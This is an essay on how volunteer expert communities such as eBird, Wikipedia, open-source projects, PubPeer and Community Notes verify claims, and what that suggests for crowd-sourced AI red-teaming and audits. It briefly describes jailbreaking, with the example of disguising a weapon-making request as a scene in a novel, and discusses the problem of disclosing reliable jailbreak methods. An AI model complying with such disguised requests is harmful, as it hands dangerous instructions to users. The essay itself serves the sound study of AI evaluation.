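# Informal expert communities as independent evaluators of AI: what amateur and volunteer knowledge networks suggest for crowd-sourced red-teaming and audits

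## What are informal expert communities, and how could they evaluate AI?

An informal expert community is a group of people skilled in a subject who recognise and correct one another's work, though none of them has much formal authority over the others. Examples include birdwatchers who check each other's sightings and many groups of open-source programmers. Most members are unpaid, yet scientists, companies and the public rely on their work. AI companies and governments now want outsiders to test AI systems, and such volunteers could in principle do some of that testing.

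The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online mathematics project, is a good example of an informal expert community. It studies Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a small table of instructions. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked which machine of a given size runs longest before it stops. The question is difficult because machines that never stop do not count, and someone has to prove that each of them will run for ever. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but for decades nobody could prove that this was the maximum for five-state machines.

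Individuals tried to settle the question first. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet, published a program that left only 43 machines undecided, but others had great trouble verifying its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In 2022 Tristan Stérin opened a website where anyone could join in. Most contributors had no academic post and never met, as Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues recount in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), and some stayed anonymous. They wrote programs that each settle the question for a whole family of machines. The group trusted a program only if it came with a written proof of correctness and an independent contributor had reproduced it with matching results. In spring 2024 a contributor called mxdys surprised the others with a version of the entire argument in Coq. This software checks every step of a proof mechanically, so strangers could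 accept the result without knowing who mxdys was. The proof covered 181,385,789 machines and confirmed the 1989 figure.

### Communities, crowds and rules

Skelet had been largely right. Blanchard and colleagues used a simplified and improved version of one of his techniques to decide more than 99.8% of the machines that do not fall into simple loops. In 2003 he had the skill but no group of people able and willing to check his work. A lucky observation does not make a community either. In 2021 Jeremiah Harris, who owns a plant nursery in the United States, posted a photograph of himself beside a giant waterlily in Colombia. Specialist botanists later recognised a new species in the picture and did the checking (Cara, 2026, *Someone Posted an Instagram Selfie. Scientists Spotted a Giant New Species*).

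A crowd, by contrast, consists of many contributors who need not know one another and whose separate answers someone else combines. *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, which the legal scholar Yochai Benkler drafted in 2001, gives the example of NASA's Clickworkers project, which asked the public to mark craters on maps of Mars. In six months the site drew more than 85,000 visitors and collected 1.9 million entries, and people who contributed only once did 37% of the work. Several people marked each crater, and software averaged their marks to cancel out mistakes and sabotage. The combined result came very close to that of an experienced geologist, though clickworkers did not have to correct one another or know much about craters. Averaging would not have worked in the Busy Beaver Challenge, because a contributor who shows that a machine stops is right even if nine others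 think it runs for ever.

Professions and firms also contain experts who correct each other, but they have powers that volunteer groups generally lack. A medical regulator decides who may practise and can strike a doctor off. An employer assigns work and can dismiss people who do it badly. Some volunteer bodies have acquired similar powers through formal governance, meaning written rules, assigned offices and a recognised procedure for settling disputes and removing people.

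Informal expert communities vary in how much formal structure they have. The Busy Beaver Challenge is near the informal end. Anyone could join the chat, contributors used whatever programming language they liked, and the group needed hardly any moderation. But it had a founder, a rule about what counted as a result, and a few "research maintainers" who kept track of what the group knew. Slashdot, a technology news forum, had more structure when Benkler described it. Paid editors chose the stories, and software gave selected readers five points each to use in rating comments. The Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites, was more formal. Volunteers had to apply to become editors, some did not get in, and seniority counted when editors reviewed each other's work. The English-language Wikipedia is more formal still, since its editors elect a committee that can ban people. Debian, a volunteer-built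 version of the Linux operating system, is at the formal end, with a written constitution and a yearly election for project leader.

Communities without formal governance usually still have some rules, and they may also have leaders. The activist Jo Freeman argued in the 1970s that groups with no declared leadership tend to acquire a hidden one.

### How volunteers produce knowledge together

Benkler wanted to explain how thousands of volunteers had built Linux and the Apache web server. Economists at the time recognised two main ways of organising production, either through managers giving orders inside a firm or through buyers and sellers trading in a market. The volunteers had relied on neither, yet their software competed with the products of the largest companies.

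Benkler called this peer production and argued that its main advantage is in matching people to tasks. People know far better than any manager how able and keen they are to do a particular job at a given time, and this knowledge is very hard to write into a contract. Volunteers who choose their own tasks act on it directly, but they also misjudge themselves, so a project needs some way to catch their mistakes. The other advantage comes from scale. A firm can assign only its own staff to its own projects, whereas anyone can attempt any part of an open project. Because talent varies so much, Benkler expected output to grow faster than the number of people and resources involved.

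All this holds only for work that splits into independent pieces, each small enough for someone with little time to spare, and that takes little effort to put back together. Benkler thought that motive hardly matters under these conditions, since with enough people and small enough pieces, nearly any reason for taking part is sufficient. The remaining problem is integration, which means combining contributions and keeping out the bad ones. Projects have managed it through peer review, through automatic averaging, and sometimes by reintroducing a little hierarchy. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, makes the stronger claim that every successful project of this kind has some step at which contributions are accepted or rejected. In open-source software, that step is the decision whether to merge a proposed change into the code.

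Benkler argued mostly from projects that had succeeded, so his account explains how peer production can work but not how often it does. It fits the search for faults in a chatbot very well, because that work divides easily into small tasks. A Tamil speaker, for example, can look for bad medical advice without waiting for anyone else. It is less clear that the account fits the work of integrating the results. Someone has to decide whether each reported fault is real, whether it is new and how much it matters, and there is no obvious reason why that should take little effort.

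The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who do it. Sociologists who study physicists typically reach interactional expertise, so they can follow a dispute about a gravitational-wave detector but could not help settle it.

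Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Collins and Evans cite Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew a great deal about how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on that land, and they had lived beside a nuclear plant for decades. Government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists' own. By the same reasoning, they argue, a scientist speaking outside their own specialism has no more authority than any other citizen. Experience alone is not enough either, since people can do something for years without becoming experts in it.

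Two groups can pool their knowledge as long as one of them learns to converse with the other. In Cumbria, that should have been the scientists. In AI testing, it would usually have to be whoever receives the reports. A nurse who notices a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose has contributory expertise in nursing but may know nothing about how the chatbot works, so the warning is useful only if the recipient can understand it. A more awkward case is the hobbyist who picks up the vocabulary of AI safety online and can talk about it convincingly without ever having run a sound test. Collins and Evans concede that the boundaries between their categories blur, but a volunteer group still needs some way to distinguish people who can run sound tests from those who can only talk about AI safety.

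### What testing an AI system involves

AI evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what harm it causes. The simplest kind resembles a school exam. Testers ask a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, several hundred questions and mark the answers.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or break its rules to find its weaknesses. A tester might disguise a request for weapon-making instructions as a scene in a novel and see whether the model complies. One success proves that the weakness exists, but even a hundred failed attempts are only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the next tester may be more inventive.

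An audit determines whether a system meets a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for inspecting the leading AI developers, auditing includes verifying specific claims, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. To verify such a claim, an auditor may want internal test results, system logs, staff interviews and board minutes.

Volunteers can evaluate and red-team any product they can log in to, but they would struggle to audit one in this fuller sense. Most outside testers have black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its replies but cannot look inside it. They also have no access to systems that a company uses only internally. Open-weight models are a partial exception because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and examine. Even then, outsiders cannot examine the developer's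 records and decisions.

The tester's relationship to the developer also matters. First-party testers belong to the developer's organisation, second-party testers work for it under contract, and third-party testers have neither tie. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI audits under European law, makes the same distinctions based on contracts. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, an MIT doctoral student, gives OpenAI's network of invited red-teamers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as second-party examples. Longpre's third parties include any user, journalist, researcher or well-meaning hacker who reports a fault.

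Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a third-party audit as one done by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the job, usually working to standards set in advance. It notes that, by convention, the journalists, academics and non-profit groups who exposed many of the worst faults in AI systems are not considered auditors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers typically share non-public material with outsiders under privately negotiated contracts. Many of the organisations that the press calls third-party evaluators would therefore be second parties, if the test is whether they have a contract with the developer. Volunteers are third parties in the strict sense because the developer neither employs them nor has a contract with them.

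*AI auditing* (2024) describes the advantages and drawbacks of being an external auditor. External auditors choose their own targets, guided by the people whose concerns they represent. But they struggle to get information, and after they publish they may face retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

### Why outsiders are wanted now

By autumn 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, as Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union that develops ways to measure advanced AI, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of the technology.

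One reason for outside evaluation is that the people who judge whether a model is safe to release work for the company that gains from releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Another reason is that company teams may not represent the range of people who use their models. Longpre put the number of users at about a billion in 2025, speaking dozens of languages, and doubted that any company's testing team had a fluent speaker of each. A volunteer community might help with both problems, though I expect it to help more with coverage, which depends on a variety of people, than with conflicts of interest, where checking a company's judgment often depends on access to its own records.

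Professional evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for testing them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Critics have attacked some evaluators over their ties to the effective altruism movement, as Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

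Adding volunteers would not automatically improve AI evaluation. The Busy Beaver Challenge had a fixed question, machines that behave identically on every run, and eventually a program that could check the whole proof. A chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again, and its developer may change it before anyone tries to reproduce a reported problem. No proof assistant can certify that a reply was harmful. But other volunteer communities have produced dependable knowledge about subjects much messier than Turing machines. Which features of those communities made their work reliable, and does AI testing have them?

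## How do volunteers check each other's claims?

Birdwatchers may have to judge a claim about a bird they never saw, because a rare bird can leave within the hour. The Busy Beaver group did not have this problem, since a Turing machine does the same thing for everyone who runs it. Wikipedia editors, open-source programmers and volunteers who look for faulty data in scientific papers have each found other ways to check strangers' work.

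### A rare bird

The Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs eBird, a database of more than two billion bird sightings that anyone can add to. Suppose a birdwatcher in Lubbock County, Texas, reports a Common Raven. Volunteers who know the area have set the highest count they would expect for each species on any date, and for Common Ravens that count is zero all year. The software therefore flags the record and asks for details. According to eBird, the observer should describe the bird and explain how they ruled out similar species, rather than just writing "seen well", and should attach a photograph or sound recording if possible.

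The volunteers adjust these limits as they learn which mistakes people make. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies gives the example of the Red-headed Woodpecker, which many beginners report during the Great Backyard Bird Count when they have seen the more common Red-bellied Woodpecker. Local volunteers may tighten the filter for the event. When they change a filter permanently, the software rechecks all of the region's old records, so an observer may get a question about a bird they reported years ago.

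A flagged record stays off the public maps until a volunteer reviewer for the region has looked at it. The reviewer may email the observer for more information before accepting the record or marking it "unconfirmed". An unconfirmed record remains on the observer's own list, and the reviewer cannot alter it. Any user who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can also report a photograph as misidentified, and the report goes to the same reviewer.

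When Kelling (2018) described eBird's review process in *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, more than 1,300 volunteers were checking records. Since 2002 they had examined almost 23 million records in over 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds each, and they were confirming 57% of them. The database had by then passed half a billion records, so volunteers had reviewed fewer than one in twenty.

A records committee also rules on reports of the rarest birds. Committees are much slower, so eBird's reviewers make a provisional judgement first and usually adopt the committee's decision later, though eBird does not require this. Under the California Bird Records Committee's *Bylaws*, last revised in January 2026, nine unpaid members study the descriptions, photographs and recordings and then vote. They may not lobby one another or abstain. The committee accepts an identification if no more than one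 member votes against it and rejects it if five or more do. If two to four vote against it, members vote again after seeing everyone's votes and comments, so they can answer each other's reasons and change their minds. After three rounds without a decision, they discuss the record at a meeting and hold a final vote, in which two votes against the identification are enough to reject it.

An observer cannot withdraw a record once it is in circulation. Anyone with substantial new evidence may ask the committee to reopen a rejected record. The committee permanently keeps the original documents, votes and comments, and shows them to anyone who asks.

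The archive has allowed the California Bird Records Committee to reverse at least one decision. In January 2014 John Garrett photographed a sea duck on Monterey Bay, and the committee at first declined to accept it as a Stejneger's Scoter, an Asian species that then had no accepted record in California. Ornithologists have since learned more about how to tell this species from its relatives. The committee reviewed the slightly blurred photographs again, consulted European experts and accepted the bird as the state's first, as Benson, Birch and Brady (2026) report in *The 50th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee*.

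Some disputes end in a weaker claim that everyone can support. Most committee members thought a goose at Arcata in late 2024 had many features of a Taiga Bean-Goose, and they had calculated ratios of its bill and head measurements from photographs. Other features fitted the Tundra Bean-Goose better, and some Japanese and European experts thought it was that species. The committee rejected the original identification and accepted the bird as either a Taiga or a Tundra Bean-Goose.

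Benson and colleagues list 208 records in all, of which the committee accepted 178, or 86%. The equivalent committee in Texas accepted 159 of 171, or 93%, according to Carpenter and Leopold's *Texas Bird Records Committee Report for 2024*. Both rates are well above eBird's 57%. People who take the trouble to send documents to a committee presumably have better evidence than someone whose phone entry has just triggered a filter, so the higher rates don't mean the committees are lenient.

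Volunteers also decide faster when a claim comes with good evidence. NTBC's *2025 Scarce & Rare Species* (2026), the status list of a bird club in north-east England, includes Greenland White-fronted Geese at two places on 19 April 2025. The club's committee accepted one record from photographs, but more than a year later it was still waiting for a written description of the other.

### A Wikipedia edit

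Wikipedia mostly publishes edits before volunteers check them. If someone changes the date of a battle in an English-language article, readers normally see the new date at once. The edit also appears in a public list of recent changes, which volunteers called patrollers watch.

Software helps volunteers choose which edits to check. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) describes how this works on Wikipedia's sister project for structured data, where people make about two edits a second. A program scores each edit by how likely it is to be damaging. Bots use the scores to undo some edits automatically, which is safe only if the program is very rarely wrong about them. Patrollers use the scores to decide which of the remaining edits to review, and the developers accept a fair number of false alarms at this stage so that little damage is missed.

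Undoing an edit is called reverting. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) defines a revert as a version of an article that is identical to an earlier version, with another version in between that was most likely a damaging edit. A patroller can revert an edit in a click or two because Wikipedia keeps the full text of every version, along with its author and any comment the author left.

A Wikipedia editor whose change is undone can object on the article's talk page, where anyone can join in. The usual question there is whether a reliable published source supports the change, and editors are not supposed to settle it from their own knowledge. This makes checking easier, since a volunteer who knows nothing about the subject can still compare the article with a book, but it won't catch a mistake copied from the book. Two editors who keep undoing each other's work can ask uninvolved editors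 for their opinions, and administrators can block anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in a day. The argument stays on the talk page or in its archive, and the article's history shows who changed what.

Wikipedia editors revert some people's work far more than others'. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) compared edits to articles between 2008 and 2013. Editors reverted 5.5% of edits by registered users, 30.3% of those by people without an account, 35.2% of first edits and 41.1% of edits made through Tor, software that hides where a user is connecting from. A revert doesn't prove that the edit was bad. Wikipedia's policy is to block Tor, so editors may have reverted some good edits only because they came through it.

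### A change to open-source code

A programmer who wants to fix a fault in an open-source program sends the project the exact lines to add and remove, with an explanation. GitHub, which hosts many such projects, calls this a pull request. The best evidence that a fix works is a small test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The project's servers usually run that test and all the existing ones before anyone reads the change, so reviewers don't have to spend time on code that plainly breaks something.

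Reviewers then comment line by line. They look for problems the tests would miss, and may reject working code that nobody will be able to maintain. On a public project, almost anyone can object to a change, but only the maintainers, who control the official version, can merge it. An author who loses the argument can revise the code, give up, or copy the whole program and develop a separate version, which programmers call forking. The project's history records who wrote each change, and maintainers can use it years later to trace a fault and undo it.

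In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly tested Linux's reviewers by submitting a few deliberately flawed changes. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later investigated and found that the reviewers had rejected or ignored all the flawed changes. A handful of attempts is far too few to estimate how often a bad change gets through. The maintainers were angry at having spent unpaid hours on an experiment they had not agreed to, and in 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the university.

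### An allegation about a scientific paper

Journals send papers to expert referees before publication, but referees seldom see the raw data and generally assume that the authors are honest. PubPeer, a website started in 2012, lets anyone comment on published papers, and many commenters use pseudonyms. In a typical allegation, a volunteer notices that two pictures, supposedly from different experiments, are the same picture, with one rotated or cropped. The volunteer posts them side by side and marks the parts that match.

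PubPeer expects comments to rest on evidence that other readers can check, such as the paper's own figures. Anyone can compare the two pictures and disagree with the comment. The authors can reply in the same thread, and their best reply is the original, uncropped image.

If the authors have no good answer, the volunteer can write to the journal and the authors' university. Only the journal can correct or retract the paper, and the university is usually the only body that can demand the laboratory notebooks. Neither has much reason to act quickly. *Nature* published an influential paper on Alzheimer's disease in 2006 and retracted it in 2024, two years after the work of the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag made doubts about its images widely known.

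Volunteers generally avoid the word "fraud". A duplicated image is visible to everyone, but it could result from a careless mix-up of files, and accusing someone of deceit can bring a lawsuit. Their comments stay attached to the paper on PubPeer whatever the journal decides.

### What makes checking cheap

These procedures have four conditions in common. Checking a claim takes less work than producing it, the checker has something to inspect, the people involved share a standard of evidence, and a public record remains after the dispute. Each community has trouble when one of these conditions is missing.

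A false sighting of a common bird takes seconds to invent and is practically impossible to disprove, since failing to find a robin tomorrow doesn't show that there wasn't one today. eBird therefore hardly checks such records. To test what this lets through, Streby and three anonymous colleagues opened accounts for 196 fictitious birdwatchers in 2017 and submitted lists of birds that nobody had seen (*Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, 2026). Of the records in the study's final analysis, eBird had accepted all 19,295 that fell within its filters. Another 93 fell slightly outside them. Reviewers accepted 27 of these within two months. The other 66 never became public, because reviewers had either rejected them or still not dealt with them more than two and a half years later.

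The preprint goes on to argue that eBird's data almost entirely reflect what its organisers already expect, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence. Reviewers accepted 29% of the unexpected fakes, and the preprint treats this as the maximum acceptance rate for true but unexpected sightings. But reviewers were right to reject the fakes, which were submitted with only a stock phrase as support. A real observer could have sent a photograph. Alexander Lin-Moore, commenting publicly on *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, objected that eBird had kept out most of the fakes that triggered its controls, as it was meant to. The preprint also says that rejected records typically vanish from the observer's account, which contradicts eBird's own description. The result for common birds is much harder to dismiss, because nothing in eBird's procedure would stop a plausible false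 report of one.

When there is good evidence to inspect, the person who finds something doesn't have to be the person who understands it. In October 2025, some people in Shetland who were not birdwatchers noticed an unusual bird. It had gone by the time photographs reached members of the local rarities committee, but the photographs were enough to identify it as a Great Crested Flycatcher, an American species. The species joined the official national list in August 2026, according to the British Ornithologists' Union's *Changes to the British List (13 Aug 2026)*.

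Photographs are becoming less trustworthy. eBird forbids contributors to use AI tools that invent detail, because people often use them unknowingly when trying to sharpen a picture. In one test, researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 a photograph of an Epaulet Oriole, a South American rainforest bird, and asked it to make the picture look better. The result looked almost exactly like a Red-winged Blackbird, a common North American species from a different genus. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* reports that on iNaturalist, a site for sightings of all kinds of wildlife, just 1,400 of more than 610 million images are flagged for AI use. That count may be too low, since convincing alterations go unnoticed. A saved conversation with a chatbot is even easier to alter than a photograph, so someone checking a report about an AI system would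 want to obtain the same reply independently.

Sometimes checkers can inspect something, but not the thing they need to see. In 2024 Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many versions of Linux include. A script that helped to activate the back door was in the package that users downloaded but missing from the public source code, so someone who reviewed only the source code would not have seen the script. Science has had similar trouble with private data. Streby and colleagues recall that leading medical journals retracted several papers on Covid-19 because they relied on tens of thousands of patient records, compiled by a third party, that nobody could verify.

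Programmers can often settle an argument about evidence by running a machine test. Morris and Mietchen (2010) point out in *Collaborative Structuring of Knowledge by Experts and the Public* that code that doesn't compile needs more work whoever wrote it, but two people writing an encyclopedia article may disagree about what counts as knowledge. They contributed to Citizendium, a rival encyclopedia founded by Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger, and favoured its solution of requiring real names and giving people with verified expertise a special role in resolving disputes. Wikipedia relies instead on its sourcing rules, which help only while the people in charge apply them. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators on the Croatian edition spent years banning dissenters and reverting their edits while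 introducing far-right disinformation.

Volunteers can share a standard without writing it down in detail. The California Bird Records Committee lets each member decide what makes a sighting convincing. Its rules set how many members must agree, and those who vote against a record are expected to explain why, so over several rounds everyone learns what the others find persuasive. This probably works because all nine members have spent years looking at the same kinds of birds. Volunteers judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful might have much less in common.

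The Hastings Rarities show how much checking a claim can depend on records made at the time. Between 1892 and 1930, an unusually large number of rare birds were reported within 20 miles of Hastings, on England's south coast. In 1962 the journal *British Birds* published an argument that so many could not be genuine and proposed deleting 595 records, including 16 species otherwise unknown in Britain at the time. *A reassessment of issues surrounding the Hastings Rarities* (2021) notes that specimens existed for 542 of the records. But the specimens could only confirm the species, and the dispute was about where the birds had been shot. The critics had to argue from statistics, and suspicion fell on George Bristow, a local taxidermist who had died in 1947. The 2021 paper finds possible weaknesses in those statistics and argues that the case against Bristow was "based on probability and innuendo".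 Without better records from the time, it is hard to see how anyone could settle the matter now.

### Before or after publication?

Open-source projects check a change before it enters the official version, and eBird does the same with sightings its filters flag. Many Wikipedia editors have resisted this approach because they feared it would put off newcomers and overload experienced editors. Several language editions tried it anyway, with a system called FlaggedRevs that hides certain edits from readers until a trusted editor approves them. Tran (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, used data from 17 large editions and found that the system was very effective at hiding bad edits. People without accounts may have contributed somewhat less, but the effects on the amount and quality of work were moderate at most.

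When submissions pile up, the easiest way for the people approving them to cope is to look at each one less closely. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and others post papers before journals have reviewed them, was already checking papers lightly when Reyes-Galindo (2016) studied it in *Automating the Horae*. Fewer than six full-time staff and 135 listed moderators, nearly all unpaid, handled about 100,000 submissions a year. Software screened the papers first, and any paper that nobody flagged appeared automatically. The moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed relied mostly on titles, references and familiar names, and read very few papers in full. One thought he had rejected three to five papers in ten years. Such a check can keep out obvious nonsense, but it isn't designed to find a false result in a paper that looks normal.

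Checking after publication has no deadline and is open to people no editor would have thought to ask. Morris and Mietchen saw no compelling reason to believe that peer review works better before publication, and suggested that journals had adopted prepublication review because printed pages were scarce. But nobody in particular has to check a published claim, so readers may rely on an error until somebody notices it. The Alzheimer's paper, for example, stood for 18 years. Blatant vandalism on Wikipedia rarely lasts long because it is easy to recognise and many people are watching.

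Communities can approve a claim and still leave it open to revision. For each finished article, Citizendium kept an expert-approved version that readers could cite and a draft that any registered contributor could keep editing. eBird holds back surprising records and later reopens old ones when its filters change. Open-source projects make an exception to open review for security flaws, which they usually ask people to report privately until a fix is ready, because a public report would also show attackers what to do. A volunteer who finds a reliable way to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot has the same problem, since other volunteers cannot check the method without learning it.

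## How does reputation work when no one is in charge?

Volunteers seldom have time to examine every claim closely, so they also consider who made it. Reputation is what others infer about a contributor's reliability from past work. Birdwatchers mostly keep track of it from memory. If someone has twice mistaken a buzzard for an eagle, the local regulars will want a photograph the next time that person reports an eagle. They may set off at once to see the bird if the report comes from someone who is usually right. arXiv's moderators similarly relied on familiar names.

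Reputation based on members' memories needs no rules or officials, but it works only among people who know of one another. A good birdwatcher who moves to another county has to build a reputation again, and the regulars may discount someone out of dislike. Larger communities often use points that a website awards by fixed rules, or scores that software computes from how far people's judgements agree. The people who run the site have to choose these rules and formulas, so they have some authority even if they never judge a claim themselves.

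### What a track record adds

Suppose a volunteer group receives reports of faults in a chatbot and gives each one a quick check. The check passes 90% of real reports and 20% of false ones. The group's regulars are right half the time, and newcomers are right 5% of the time. For every 1,000 reports from each, the results would be:

| | Regulars | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 500 | 50 |
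| Real reports that pass | 450 | 45 |
| False reports that pass | 100 | 190 |
| Chance that a passing report is real | 82% | 19% |

The check is equally good in both columns. The results differ only because of the prior, the estimate of how likely a report is to be real before anyone checks it. If we ignored the prior, we would treat a newcomer's report that passes the check as far more reliable than it is.

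This is hard on newcomers who are good at the work. Suppose that one newcomer in ten is as reliable as the regulars and the other nine are always wrong, which also averages 5%. A passing report from one of the able newcomers is 82% likely to be right, but the group cannot tell which newcomers are able, so it treats the report as 19% likely to be right. If it investigates only reports that are more likely real than not, it discards all 45 real reports from newcomers. A newcomer's report would have to pass three independent checks of this quality to reach 83%, roughly the same as a regular's report after one check.

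If the group investigated newcomers' reports anyway, it would look into about five passing reports for each real fault, compared with 1.2 for regulars. In this example, one confirmed report would be enough to identify an able newcomer, so some of that effort would be useful later. A group that never makes the effort will eventually run short of regulars.

Wikipedia editors revert first edits at a high rate, which is consistent with this kind of suspicion. According to the lecture notes *Newcomers and Hazing*, 60% of people who register as editors never make another edit after their first 24 hours. That doesn't show reverts drove them away, because many may only have wanted to fix one thing.

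A contributor's reputation matters less when others can check the work reliably. It hardly matters when a proof checker can verify the work, as in the Busy Beaver group, but reports about chatbots can rarely be checked as reliably.

### Points

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, people gain points when others vote for their answers, and those with enough points can do things such as edit other people's posts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) notes that a voter loses a point for voting against an answer, which discourages unwarranted criticism. On bug-bounty platforms, through which companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws, valid reports raise a researcher's score and bad ones can lower it. Companies can restrict submissions to people with good records, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer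 program, found that such settings did not stop bad reports.

A stranger can easily read a points total, but the total reflects only what the formula counts. On Stack Overflow, a quick answer to a common beginner's question can earn more points than a day's work on an obscure one, because more people see it. If volunteers earned a point for every fault they found in a chatbot, they could raise their totals by submitting twenty rewordings of the same trick.

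This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Prost gives examples from science, where researchers have formed citation cartels and people have inflated citation counts with fabricated documents that Google Scholar indexed. Ratings can be unreliable for a different reason when people can rate each other back. On eBay, such ratings were overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, partly because people feared retaliation.

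Prost proposes scoring people on several measures and ranking them by their lowest score, so that inflating one score doesn't help. In simulations with invented data, this lowered the rank of networks of fake accounts and groups of colluding users, unless they cheated only slightly. But it also made honest users' ranks match the quality of their work less closely. The simulated community rarely settled whether a criticism was justified, because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

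### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses computed agreement. Contributors write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, which meant that a large group with the same politics could promote a note that everyone else thought was wrong. Twitter, as X was then called, replaced this rule with a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts the rating that a person u will give to a note n:

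predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to find notes helpful, and iᵤ is how much more or less lenient this rater is than average. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, both on a single scale that runs from negative to positive. Their product raises the prediction if the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score, which represents the support that neither lenient raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

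Nobody tells the software what anyone's politics are. It works out all these numbers together from the ratings, by looking for the values that make the following total as small as possible across every rating r:

(r − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part penalises wrong predictions and the rest penalises large numbers. Because the penalty on scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints, the software attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. X shows a note publicly if its score reaches 0.40. In the 2022 version, notes scoring −0.08 or lower counted as "not helpful", and those in between needed more ratings.

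As a simplified example, suppose there are two camps at +1 and −1 on the scale, with equally lenient members and a general average of 0.5, and ignore the penalties on large numbers. Two notes each receive 100 ratings, 90 of them favourable. All 90 of note A's supporters are in the +1 camp, and all ten critics are in the −1 camp. Giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 fully explains these ratings, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its score is 0. Note B is supported by nine-tenths of each camp. Viewpoint explains none of that support, so the note's score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, just enough for X to display it.

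A single scale cannot represent every disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) and expects to add more as its data grow. The model also measures agreement rather than truth, so a mistake that both camps share would score well.

Raters have reputations too. In the 2022 version, the software first gave every note a provisional label, then dropped raters whose ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time and recalculated everything. Together with a similar test for note writers, this removed about half of all raters.

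In September 2022 the company also made permission to write notes depend on how often a person's ratings matched the final result. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues argue in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that this encouraged people in the minority to vote with the majority. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received fewer notes than others. Conformity would explain all this, but the weaker correlation could equally mean that people had become fairer. Elon Musk also bought the company that October, so the rule was not the only change. Even so, rewarding people for agreeing with the result is risky, because combining many judgements works best when people make them independently.

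### How well Community Notes works

Volunteers' notes seem to be accurate, at least on one well-documented subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Notes about breaking news may be less accurate, since there is less published evidence to check them against. Notes also influenced readers in Wojcik and colleagues' randomised test on Twitter, where people who could see them were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the annotated posts.

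Most notes arrive late, however. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of a note, whereas a post gets half its reposts in about 6 hours on average. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 before raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the health notes.

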